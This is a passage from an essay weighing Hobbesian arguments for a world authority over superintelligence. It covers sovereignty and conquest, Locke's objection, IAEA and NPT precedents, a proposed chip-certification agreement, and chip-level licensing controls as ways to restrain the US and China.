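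Hobbes thought that people were roughly equal in power, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others, so nobody could feel safe without a sovereign. A state that controlled a superintelligence might no longer be vulnerable to anyone. It could then become sovereign by conquest, which Hobbes also recognised as a route to power. If the race is likely to end this way, states have to choose between an authority they design together and one the winner imposes on them.

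Hobbes himself did not call for a world government. He wrote that kings point their weapons at each other like gladiators, but that their subjects can still work and prosper behind the borders, so war between states is less miserable than war between individuals. Anyone making a Hobbesian case for a world government has to show that technology has removed this difference. Nuclear weapons arguably removed it in the 1940s, and states still rejected the Baruch Plan.

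An authority able to punish the United States or China would have to be stronger than both. It would need a large army, or control over something they could not do without, such as the most advanced AI. The two countries are unlikely to give it either one. O'Keefe thinks that states will be "quite jealous of their sovereignty" over their AI industries, and that nobody yet knows how to design an international regulator they would trust. The technology's value makes a central enforcer more useful but also makes states less willing to create one.

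They would have good reason to hesitate. John Locke objected that Hobbes's remedy was like escaping from polecats and foxes only to be devoured by lions. His objection is stronger against a world authority with sole control of superintelligence, because its subjects could not flee to another country or hope that a rival power would defeat it. One commenter on the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that concentrates it in the hands of the people carrying it out, and that they have reason to switch.

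Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the obstacle to an agreement may not be enforcement. If states can detect each other's cheating in time and can respond, they don't need a sovereign, and if they can't detect it, a sovereign would need the same inspectors. A Hobbesian can answer that states fear inspection only because their rivals might attack them, and that a strong enough authority would prevent the attack. But states would then have to trust that authority with all the secrets they were afraid to show each other.

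Several kinds of authority are stronger than a promise among equals but weaker than a world government. The NPT already relies on one, since the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. This has worked against some smaller states. It could not restrain the United States or China, the two countries an AI agreement most needs to bind, because each can veto the Council's decisions.

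*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency that would certify how well each country regulates frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would stop countries without a certificate from importing advanced chips. The agency would not need an army, because the countries that make the chips would enforce its decisions. The paper also considers having the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in one joint project. That would end the race among the partners, but it would give them a lot of power and do nothing to reassure China.

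O'Keefe mentions a more speculative possibility, building controls into the chips. Large clusters of chips could be made to stop working unless their licence was renewed every few weeks with the consent of both the American and Chinese governments. Either government could then halt a dangerous project before it was finished. This is the power a Hobbesian wants for the sovereign, but neither government would have to hand it to a third party. Each could also shut down the other's economy in a quarrel over something else, so both would want strict rules about when to refuse consent. O'Keefe says nobody knows how well such controls would withstand a determined and well-funded government, and they would not affect chips that a country made for itself in secret.
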